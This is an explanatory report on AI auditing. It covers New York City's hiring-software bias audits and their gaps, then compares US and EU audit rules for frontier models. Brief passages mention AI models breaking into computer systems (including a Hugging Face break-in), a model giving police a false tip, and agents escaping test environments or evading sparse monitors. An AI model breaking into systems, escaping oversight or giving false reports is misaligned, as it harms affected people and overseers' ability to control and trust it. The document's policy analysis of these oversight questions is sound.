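New York City was the first place to require independent bias audits of commercial AI. Since July 5, 2023, the city has enforced Local Law 144, which bars employers from using certain hiring software unless an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year. These audits are far simpler than an audit of a frontier model. The auditor counts how many people of each sex and race the software favoured, and the employer publishes the result.

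### What the law requires

The law covers software that uses machine learning, statistics or similar methods to assess people who have applied for a job or are up for promotion. *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), a guide from the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP), explains that the law covers early screening of applicants, but not searching for people to invite to apply. The law applies only to jobs at an office in the city at least part of the time, and to remote jobs associated with an office there.

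For an audit to be required, the software must also "substantially assist or replace" human judgement. Under the city's rules, this means that the employer relies on the software's output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. An employer that gives a program's score 40 percent of the weight, and the interview and past experience 30 percent each, needs an audit. Another employer using the same program wouldn't need one if it gave the score 30 percent and the other two 35 percent each.

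The employer is responsible for the audit, even if it rents the software from a vendor. Auditors don't count as independent if they work for the employer or the vendor, have a significant financial interest in either, or helped to develop, distribute or use the software. The city doesn't approve auditors, and employers can choose and pay their own, as Gujarat's factories did.

The employer must post a summary on its website with the audit's date, the source of the data, the number of applicants in each group and the results. It must also tell applicants who live in the city about the software at least ten business days before using it. Penalties range from $375 to $1,500 per violation, according to the law firm Gibson Dunn (2023), and can build up daily, so a year of maximum fines for one violation would total $547,500.

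### The impact ratio

Auditors must calculate an "impact ratio" for each group, which is the group's selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group.

| Group | Applicants | Selected | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 200 | 80 | 40% | 1.00 |
| Women | 150 | 45 | 30% | 0.75 |

For software that gives scores, the auditor uses the share of each group that scores above the overall median.

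A federal rule of thumb, the "four-fifths rule", treats a ratio below 0.8 as evidence that a hiring practice puts a group at a disadvantage, whether or not anyone intended it. The women's ratio of 0.75 is below that threshold, but selecting three more women would have raised it to 0.8. If the software favoured neither sex, chance would produce a gap at least this wide about 5 percent of the time. A low ratio is therefore a good reason to investigate, but it doesn't prove discrimination.

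Local Law 144 sets no minimum impact ratio. An employer could publish a ratio of 0.25 and keep using the software without violating the law, though the employer might well be violating other laws against discrimination.

On December 8, 2026, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) voted to rescind the guidelines that contain the federal rule, according to TrustList's *EEOC votes to rescind the Uniform Guidelines and the four-fifths rule*, which adds that employers can still be liable for unintentional discrimination. The city's calculation never depended on the rule, but it uses race and sex categories from a federal workforce report that the EEOC voted the same day to stop requiring, according to Associated Press' *US civil rights agency drops 60-year-old requirement* (2026). The city may eventually have to define its own categories.

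### What the ratio misses

The ratio compares groups, and doesn't show whether the software chooses people who can do the job. Software that picked applicants by tossing a coin would have a ratio close to 1 for every large group. Consumer Reports' *New Research* describes a reporter who answered an interview app's questions entirely in German and scored 6 out of 9 for English. That app would still do very well in a bias audit if it were equally wrong about everyone.

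The city's rules also don't require the audit to check for bias by age or disability. Consumer Reports mentions a tutoring company that settled a federal lawsuit over claims that its software rejected women over 55 and men over 60.

Auditors may leave out any group that makes up less than 2 percent of the data. With 10,000 applicants, that could be a group of 199 people. The exemption has a sensible purpose, because ratios for very small groups are unreliable, but it means the public may learn nothing about how the software treats, for example, Native American applicants.

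Using the median can hide a large gap in who gets interviews. Suppose 500 men and 500 women apply, and 250 of each score above the median. The impact ratio is 1, meaning the rates are equal. But if the employer interviews only the top 20, and 16 of them are men, the women's ratio at that stage is 0.25.

### How many employers published audits

For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues had 155 Cornell University students look for audits as job seekers would. In October and November 2023, the students spent up to 30 minutes on each of 391 employers. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. Of the 267 employers then advertising jobs in the city, 14 had posted a report.

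The other employers didn't necessarily break the law. An employer without a report might not use such software, might use it in a way the law doesn't cover, or might be ignoring the law, and an outsider can't tell which. The researchers call this "null compliance". Of the 26 employers that answered their emails, 23 said that the law didn't apply to them. The sample was largely companies that hire Cornell graduates, plus some that the researchers already knew had posted audits, so we can't use it to estimate the rate for the whole city.

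Only 9 of the 386 published ratios were below 0.8, but employers may have withheld bad results. Several auditors told the researchers' colleagues that clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. One employer had taken down a report with low ratios before the study began.

Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues searched for more than a year for *Auditing the Audits* (2025) and found 116 audits, in 44 reports, published by early November 2024. At least one ratio was below 0.8 in 53 percent of the audits. This can be consistent with the earlier study, in which only 9 of 386 ratios were low. That study's 13 distinct reports contained about 30 ratios each, and if low ratios occur at random at that rate, about half of all reports of that length will contain at least one.

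Missing data was a bigger problem. In 83 percent of the audits, the race or sex of some applicants was unknown. Suppose that in the earlier example another 50 applicants hadn't stated their sex. If all 50 were women and the software rejected them, the women's ratio would fall from 0.75 to 0.56. If it selected them all instead, women would have a higher selection rate than men.

Gerchick and colleagues made this calculation for the published audits that gave the necessary data, and found that 70 percent of the ratios could have been below 0.8 in the worst case. They acknowledge that the missing applicants are unlikely to all belong to one group. When they assumed that these applicants had the same mix of race and sex as the rest, the share of ratios below 0.8 was 28 percent.

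Some audits contained almost no evidence about the software. The rules allow "test data" when there are too few records of real applicants, and 16 percent of the reports used it. In some cases the auditor generated the applicants' scores at random. Employers can also pool their records with those of other companies that use the same software, so a reader often can't tell how much of an audit concerns the employer that posted it.

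### What the auditors said

For *Auditing Work* (2024), Groves, Metcalf and colleagues interviewed 17 auditors and other experts between July 2023 and January 2024. Most of the auditors liked the law's aims but didn't think it worked well. They struggled to get data from software vendors, which have no duties under the law. One said the guidance on choosing data was so loose that a dishonest auditor could easily pick records that gave "stellar results".

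The interviewees also disagreed about what an independent auditor may do. Some sold advice to the clients they audited, while others thought this was incompatible with the role. Some employers had used another department of their own company as the auditor, which the city's guide rules out.

Some of the researchers had commented on the city's draft rules, and some had worked on the Cornell study, so the two studies aren't fully independent. Still, auditors had little to gain from criticising a law that brought them work, unless they hoped for a stricter one.

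### The Comptroller's audit and the city's response

In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, whose office audits state and local government, published a review of the city's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025. The Comptroller's staff made test calls to 311, the city's helpline, to complain about hiring software. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), 75 percent of the calls never reached the department responsible. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the helpline told one caller to complain to the employer.

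The department had checked 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff checked the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, including possible problems with the auditors' independence and the data they used. The department had taken the 32 names from researchers' lists of companies that had published audits, so its review covered only companies that had at least tried to comply and couldn't have caught one that had published nothing.

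The department replied that it had limited resources and saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance. But a lack of complaints is poor evidence of compliance if most complaints get lost. The department accepted 10 of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised to give clearer instructions for complaints, train its staff, ask for demonstrations of the software, and monitor whether employers renew their audits each year. It refused to study why so few people complained, to set up a process for finding violations without a complaint, or to investigate all the potential violations the Comptroller had found.

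Timko and Schmidt work for DCI, a firm that produced about a fifth of the reports in Gerchick's collection and would probably benefit from stricter enforcement. They and DLA Piper describe the main findings similarly.

In 2026 the city strengthened the department but did not change the law or its rules. *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), by the law firm WilmerHale, reports that the department has more money and staff, a new research and analytics division, and a new commissioner, Sam Levine, who previously led consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. The firm advises companies to list their automated hiring tools. Levine's early priorities also include pricing, subscriptions and workers' rights, so it is unclear how much of the extra resources will go towards Local Law 144.

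### Three explanations for the weak results

Employers have wide freedom to decide whether the law covers them. They can often avoid an audit by giving the software's score slightly less weight, or by saying that they do. Groves and colleagues found that software vendors had lobbied for narrower definitions, while civil society groups had warned that the "substantially assist" test would let employers exempt themselves. Wright and colleagues would have the law cover any software that turns applicants' data into a score or ranking, however the employer uses it. This would close the loophole, but it would also require audits from employers that barely look at the scores.

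Relying on complaints is another weakness, because an applicant who doesn't know that software rejected them has no reason to complain. An employer may also see publishing a bad result as riskier than breaking the law. Suppose an employer that doesn't publish has a 1 percent chance of receiving a full year of maximum fines, for an expected cost of $5,475. If publishing a ratio of 0.7 adds a 2 percent chance of a $1 million discrimination settlement, the expected cost of publishing is $20,000. These probabilities are invented, but an employer's lawyers could easily reach a similar conclusion.

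The published audits are of little use to applicants because the measure is so narrow. That doesn't explain why so few employers published audits, since the ratio is easy to calculate once the auditor has the data. Stricter enforcement alone would produce more reports, but they would still leave out age, disability and whether the software works.

The evidence can't show how much of the shortage of reports comes from employers' discretion and how much from weak enforcement. The city could find out by asking 200 randomly chosen employers what software they use and how much weight they give it. The main problem would be the law's definition if most of those using hiring software fell outside the law, and enforcement if most were covered but had published nothing. Wright and colleagues believed that the law gave the department no power to investigate proactively, but the Comptroller concluded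 that the department could act without waiting for complaints.

### The case for the law

One person Groves and colleagues interviewed compared the law to a "first pancake", which usually comes out badly but makes the next ones better. The law did create a public record, and outsiders could find the random test scores and the missing data only because employers had to publish something. Gerchick and colleagues have released the results of all 116 audits as a dataset that anyone can check. But the city keeps no central collection, and some employers replaced old reports with new ones at the same web address, so part of the record exists only because researchers saved copies.

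The law also helped create an auditing trade. Gerchick and colleagues counted 11 auditing organisations, and *Code & conduct* (Groves, 2024) credits the law with giving auditors a standard test. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025), in *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, describe software that their auditing company, Eticas, built to help employers comply. Some auditors said clients had begun to document their AI systems and discuss the risks more widely. However, calculating impact ratios doesn't prepare an auditor to test whether an AI agent will obey a planted instruction.

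Some employers stopped using the software, even without enforcement, according to Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back*. Defenders of the law could call this a success if the software was biased. But the people who took over the decisions may be biased too, and no law requires employers to publish impact ratios for them.

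## What laws and public commitments require

New York City made its hiring audits compulsory, but for the most capable AI models, the clearest American promise of outside auditing is a voluntary agreement between six companies and the White House. California and New York have passed laws for the companies that build such models, but these laws rely on disclosure and don't require an outside audit. The EU requires outside assessment of some AI products and yearly audits of very large online platforms. The table summarizes these requirements and commitments as of early December 2026.

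| Instrument | Who is assessed | By whom | On what | Who sees the result | What follows a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House accord (voluntary) | The six companies that signed | An outside auditor or evaluator | Whether safety controls work as intended | A committee of the company's board | The committee should see that the company fixes it; no legal penalty |
| Executive order of June 2, 2026 (voluntary) | Developers of certain frontier systems | The federal government | The system, before release | The government | No published consequence |
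| California's SB 53 | Large frontier developers | The company itself | Catastrophic risks | The public and a state emergency office | Fines of up to $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act (from January 1, 2027) | Large frontier developers | The company itself | Similar risks | The public and a state office | Fines of up to $1 million, then up to $3 million |
| EU code for general-purpose AI (voluntary, but tied to a binding law) | Signatories with the most capable models | The company and, usually, outside evaluators | Large-scale risks | The EU's AI Office | Fines under the AI Act of up to 3% of turnover or €15 million |
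| EU AI Act, high-risk systems (from December 2027) | Providers of these systems | Usually the provider, sometimes an outside body | The Act's safety requirements | Authorities, on request | No lawful sale, and similar fines |
| EU Digital Services Act | Platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly EU users | An outside auditor | Compliance with the Act | Regulators and the public | A month to respond, and possible fines of up to 6% of turnover |

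### The White House accord

President Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on September 29, 2026. "Super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes a two-page document with four commitments for companies that train and deploy frontier models.

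Each company should have internal controls that monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during both training and deployment. The controls should address cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and should stop models from breaking into computer systems. An internal team should check that the controls work and that someone fixes any faults. An independent outside auditor or evaluator should also assess the controls itself. An independent committee of the board should receive reports from all of these people and make sure the company deals with what they find.

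Suppose the maker of the computer-operating agent has a monitor that pauses the agent when it tries to leave its test environment. Under the accord, the internal team might stage escape attempts to test whether the monitor detects them. The outside auditor would stage different ones, and the board committee would get both sets of results.

Under the accord, auditors check whether a company's controls are "operating as intended" (quoted in Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety*, 2026), but the company decides what is intended. If it designed its monitor to examine one session in 10,000, an auditor could truthfully confirm that the monitor does this, even though it would miss almost every escape. Wheeler's *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough* (2026) criticizes the accord more broadly for leaving companies free to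 define the scope and scale of their own oversight. The accord also doesn't specify who qualifies as an auditor.

The September text had no dates. Officials met the six companies on December 3 and agreed on some:

| Date | Commitment |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form the internal team |
| December 31, 2026 | Hire an external auditor |
| December 31, 2026 | Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls |
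| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for the controls in place |
| January 31, 2027 | Aim to hold a meeting of the independent board committee |

The last of these is only a target, since the companies "will aim to" have the committee meet and review compliance by then, according to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. As Stan notes, an auditor has no deadline for finishing its work.

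The deadlines are in an awkward order. A company can hire its auditor a month before it has minimum standards for the auditor to check, and its board committee could meet on the day those standards take effect with no audit report to read. Even an AAL-1 audit takes at least a few weeks, so a company that hires its auditor in late December is unlikely to have results by the end of January. Outsiders can still use the dates to check on companies. On January 1, a journalist can ask each company who its auditor is and what the contract covers, although none of the four commitments obliges the company to answer.

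Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the White House announced no way to enforce the accord, which Trump called "morally binding". The administration was considering a committee of about ten people to monitor the industry, but had not decided who would sit on it or what powers it would have, according to Prokerala's *Pichai backs White House AI safety accord* (2026). The signatories accepted that it might eventually make sense to turn the measures into law, and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta called the accord "a start".

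### Government testing before release

The federal government also tests some models itself. An executive order that Trump signed on June 2, 2026, set up a voluntary 30-day window for reviewing certain frontier systems before their release, according to the Future of Life Institute. The order also provides for classified benchmarks, according to a machine-generated summary in *Promoting Advanced AI Innovation and Security* (2026), an entry in AGORA, a database of AI policy documents.

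Three months later, the framework for these reviews was still confidential. On September 9, a coalition of advocates asked the president to publish it (ARI, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026). Keeping the tests secret makes sense, but it is hard to see why the government should hide which models qualify or what officials do after a bad result. Without that information, a hospital can't conclude much from knowing that a model was reviewed.

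The government does have stronger powers. In June 2026, the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order barred all foreign nationals from using the models, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it switched both models off worldwide until the department lifted the controls. A developer considering voluntary government tests might reasonably worry that a bad result would lead to a similar order, particularly if nobody has published the threshold for one.

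### Compulsory reviews in Congress

Senators spent much of September 2026 trying to agree on a stricter law. A draft bill would have given AI companies a legal duty of care, let the federal government block unsafe models, and overridden state AI laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reported that Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, who in 2025 had proposed compulsory federal testing of advanced AI, were also pressing for a vote on their own bill.

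The bipartisan talks had stalled by September 29, the day of the accord. *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that it was unclear whether the senators could even introduce a joint bill before the November election. A Republican objection then blocked a separate AI safety bill from Senator Mark Warner, who promised to keep trying, according to *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill* (Belmore, 2026). Duball describes the accord as a temporary substitute for federal legislation, which Trump opposes.

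### California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since January 1, 2026, covers developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Its main duties apply to "large" developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million. A large developer must publish a safety framework and follow it. When it releases a new frontier model, it must also publish a summary of its assessment of catastrophic risks. These are risks that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. It must also regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of catastrophic risks from models it uses internally.

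The law requires a company's framework to describe how the company uses third parties to assess risks, and requires the company to disclose how far they were involved in assessing each new model. It does not require an outside audit, so a company could apparently comply by reporting that outsiders did very little. An earlier version of the bill would have required yearly outside audits from 2030, but legislators removed that requirement before passing the bill. California's governor had vetoed a 2024 bill, SB 1047, that also included yearly audits.

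SB 53 makes some voluntary promises enforceable. If a company covered by the law writes in its framework that outside testers will examine every new model, it must let them do so or change the framework and publish its reasons within 30 days. It also may not make materially false statements about whether it follows the framework. Without an auditor, the state depends largely on company disclosures and on whistleblowers, whom the law protects, to detect violations.

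New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, and amendments then brought it closer to California's law. It takes effect on January 1, 2027, and creates an office within the state's Department of Financial Services to oversee large developers. The two laws differ most clearly in their deadlines for reporting serious safety incidents. New York gives companies 72 hours, while California usually gives them 15 days, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

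Both deadlines start only after the company learns of the incident, so they would not have helped in the months when Anthropic had records of its models' break-ins but had not examined them. Many embarrassing failures also fall outside California's definition, which concerns deaths, injuries and catastrophic risks. For example, Claude's false tip to the Philadelphia police would almost certainly not count.

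The fines are small for companies of this size. California's maximum of $1 million per violation is 0.2 percent of annual revenue for a developer that takes in $500 million a year. In the earlier example, four more weeks of testing would have cost the agent's maker $8 million in sales, so one such fine would not change its calculation, though bad publicity and lawsuits might. Only California's attorney general can seek the fines, but a class action against OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in refers to the law, according to Duball.

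A state could also license private bodies to check AI companies. SB 813, a California bill introduced in 2025, proposed this. Its original version would have given developers certified by such a body a defence against some lawsuits over injuries and property damage. Fathom, one of AVERI's funders, has promoted the approach. The defence would give companies a reason to seek an audit without forcing them to. However, competing certifiers might attract clients by being lenient, and someone harmed by an AI system could lose in court because an auditor had missed the fault. Neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act creates such bodies.

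### General-purpose models in the EU

The EU's AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models and for "high-risk" uses of AI. Companies whose general-purpose models pose "systemic risk" must test them, reduce the risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. The Act presumes that a model poses such risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold. These duties have applied since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them with fines since August 2026.

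Companies can show that they comply with the Act by signing and following the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025. Signatories agree to test a model for systemic risks themselves and also to have qualified, independent outside evaluators test it. The Act itself doesn't require outside testing.

The code allows two exceptions. A company doesn't need outside evaluators if it can show that the model is at least as safe as one that has already been through the full process. It may also go ahead without them if it looked for qualified evaluators early enough and found none, for example after a public call lasting 20 business days. It must then account for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable. The second exception is a sensible response to the shortage of experts, but a company could also end up with no applicants because it offered poor terms.

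The code also gives at least 20 business days as an example of adequate time for an evaluation. Apollo Research had three days with GPT-6 Astra, which suggests that following the example would noticeably change some outside testing. It doesn't show that OpenAI broke the code, because other teams also tested the model and the right length depends on the test.

The evaluators' reports go to the Commission's AI Office with the company's own report on the model. The public may get only a summary. If the AI Office isn't satisfied, it can request more information, evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and the Commission can order changes or restrict the model. A company that refuses to sign the code, as Meta did in July 2025, still has to obey the Act, but must find another way to show that it does.

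### Which high-risk systems need an outside assessor

Under the AI Act, providers can carry out the conformity assessment for most kinds of high-risk AI themselves, without an independent auditor. The assessment ends with the provider declaring that the system meets the Act's requirements on matters such as data quality, record-keeping, human oversight and accuracy. When an outsider must take part, it is usually a "notified body", a private organisation that a national government has authorised for this work.

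| Kind of system | Who carries out the assessment |
|---|---|
| Hiring, exam grading, credit scoring, critical infrastructure and most other listed uses | The provider |
| Remote face recognition, emotion recognition and similar biometrics, if the provider fully applied official EU standards | The provider or a notified body, as the provider prefers |
| The same biometrics, if the standards don't exist or the provider didn't fully apply them | A notified body |
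| AI in products that already need an outside safety check, such as many medical devices | Usually the notified body that checks the product |

When the biometric system is for the police or immigration authorities, a public regulator takes the place of the notified body.

The EU classifies hiring software as high-risk, but its provider can approve it without any outsider seeing the evidence. New York City's Local Law 144 requires an independent audit, but the audit has to cover little more than impact ratios. A provider in the EU has to consider far more, including whether the software is accurate, and a regulator can demand the documents later. An applicant who wants to know whether the software is biased might still learn more from New York's narrower audit, because the employer has to publish the results.

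The computer-operating agent would probably not be high-risk if it only paid a hospital's bills, but a version designed to rank emergency patients would be. Its maker could do the assessment itself unless the software also counted as a medical device that needs an outside check, which is quite likely. Providers can also decide that a listed system isn't high-risk because it performs only a narrow task, if they document their reasoning. Like employers in New York, they therefore have some freedom to exempt themselves.

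None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but the standards were late. In May 2026, the European Parliament and the member states' governments agreed to delay the duties until December 2, 2027 for the listed uses and August 2, 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

### Yearly audits of large platforms

The EU's Digital Services Act already requires yearly audits of large online platforms and search engines. The requirement applies to services that have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU and that the Commission has formally designated. Auditors check whether a service has met its legal duties, including the duty to assess and reduce the risks from its algorithms, such as the AI that decides which posts and videos people see.

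The platform chooses and pays the auditor, but under stricter rules than AI companies face elsewhere. The auditor can't have sold the platform other services related to the audited matters in the previous year, can't audit it for more than ten years in a row, and can't take a fee that depends on the result. The auditor gives an opinion of "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative". With either of the last two, the auditor also recommends changes, and the platform has a month to adopt them or explain why it won't. The platform sends the report to regulators and later publishes it without some confidential information.

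Before the Commission can fine a company over a negative opinion, it has to investigate and reach its own decision. The fine can be up to 6 percent of the company's worldwide turnover, which is €600 million for a company with a turnover of €10 billion. Companies therefore have a good reason to take the audit seriously.

These audits are also weaker where the Act is less specific. An auditor can easily check whether a platform published a report on time, but the Act gives much less guidance on how thorough a risk assessment has to be. The auditor has to work out much of that standard with the platform, which is paying for the audit.

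### Whether audits should be mandatory

The best argument for compulsory audits is that the companies with the most to hide can stay out of voluntary ones. Microsoft and Amazon are not among the accord's signatories, Meta refused to sign the EU's code, and Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without giving it to AISI. Any of them may have had good reasons. But suppose ten companies sell computer-operating agents and six publish audits. A hospital can't tell whether the other four never commissioned an audit or got bad results and withheld them. If the law required all ten to publish, a missing report would be a violation. New York's experience suggests that this works only if companies can't easily exempt themselves and someone looks for missing reports.

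Requiring audits would also help careful companies. A developer that delays its launch by four weeks for an audit loses customers to rivals that don't, but it would lose few if they all had to do the same. A U.S. requirement would still let foreign competitors launch sooner unless it also covered products they sell in the United States, as the EU's rules do for products sold in the EU.

Supporters also argue that companies have already had the chance to regulate themselves. According to Duball's summary, The New York Times reported on the day of the accord that OpenAI had ignored staff concerns about its models' security months before the Hugging Face break-in. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center told NPR that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers would reduce the risks. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, compared the accord's measures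 to the financial controls of large corporations. That comparison is a good argument for legislation, because in the United States the Sarbanes-Oxley Act requires those controls.

Opponents have a serious point about timing because, as AISI acknowledges, the science is still immature. House Speaker Mike Johnson said that technological change had "rendered obsolete" the proposals of an earlier congressional task force on AI. A law that named particular tests could become outdated just as quickly, but companies would still have to pass them and might train their models to do so. Trump's objection that frontier models are too complex for outsiders to get into is less convincing, since the accord he had just signed calls for outsiders to do that.

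Legislators can avoid requiring tests that become outdated by writing general duties, such as a duty to assess risks thoroughly. But general duties make box-ticking easier, because almost any documented process can look thorough. This trade-off is probably the hardest problem in designing such a law. A regulator that could update the detailed requirements every few months would help, if it could hire people who understand the technology.

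The financial burden of an audit requirement depends on the size of the companies it covers. At $400,000 each, three AAL-1 audits a year would cost a developer with $500 million in revenue about 0.24 percent of that revenue. A single audit would cost a start-up with $2 million in revenue 20 percent. Thresholds like California's largely solve this problem for frontier developers, but not for hiring software or medical tools, where a small company can sell a product that harms many people. Small companies might need a cheaper, narrower audit, or one that several customers share.

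A sudden requirement could also produce bad audits, as it did in Gujarat, where plants paid auditors too little to cover proper measurements. If every frontier developer needed an auditor next year, the few capable teams would be fully booked, and less capable ones would do the remaining audits more cheaply. Legislators could phase in the requirement, starting with the largest companies, to give more people time to train as auditors.

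Some people prefer self-regulation for now. Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, says the accord is in many ways a positive step but leaves questions unanswered. The threat of lawsuits can also make companies more careful, without a regulator having to choose the right test. Anthropic warned investors in its stock-market prospectus that it could face "significant and unpredictable legal claims", according to Duball. However, lawsuits usually come after someone has been hurt, and no company could pay for the worst disasters that safety frameworks are meant to prevent.

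These objections are strongest against a law requiring auditors to certify that a model is safe. They are much weaker against a narrower law that would require the largest developers to let a qualified outsider check whether they follow their own safety frameworks, and to publish what the outsider examined and what the company withheld. SB 53 already obliges these companies to have a framework and follow it, so the narrower law would mainly add an outside check. A company with a weak framework could still pass, but its customers could at least see what it had promised.
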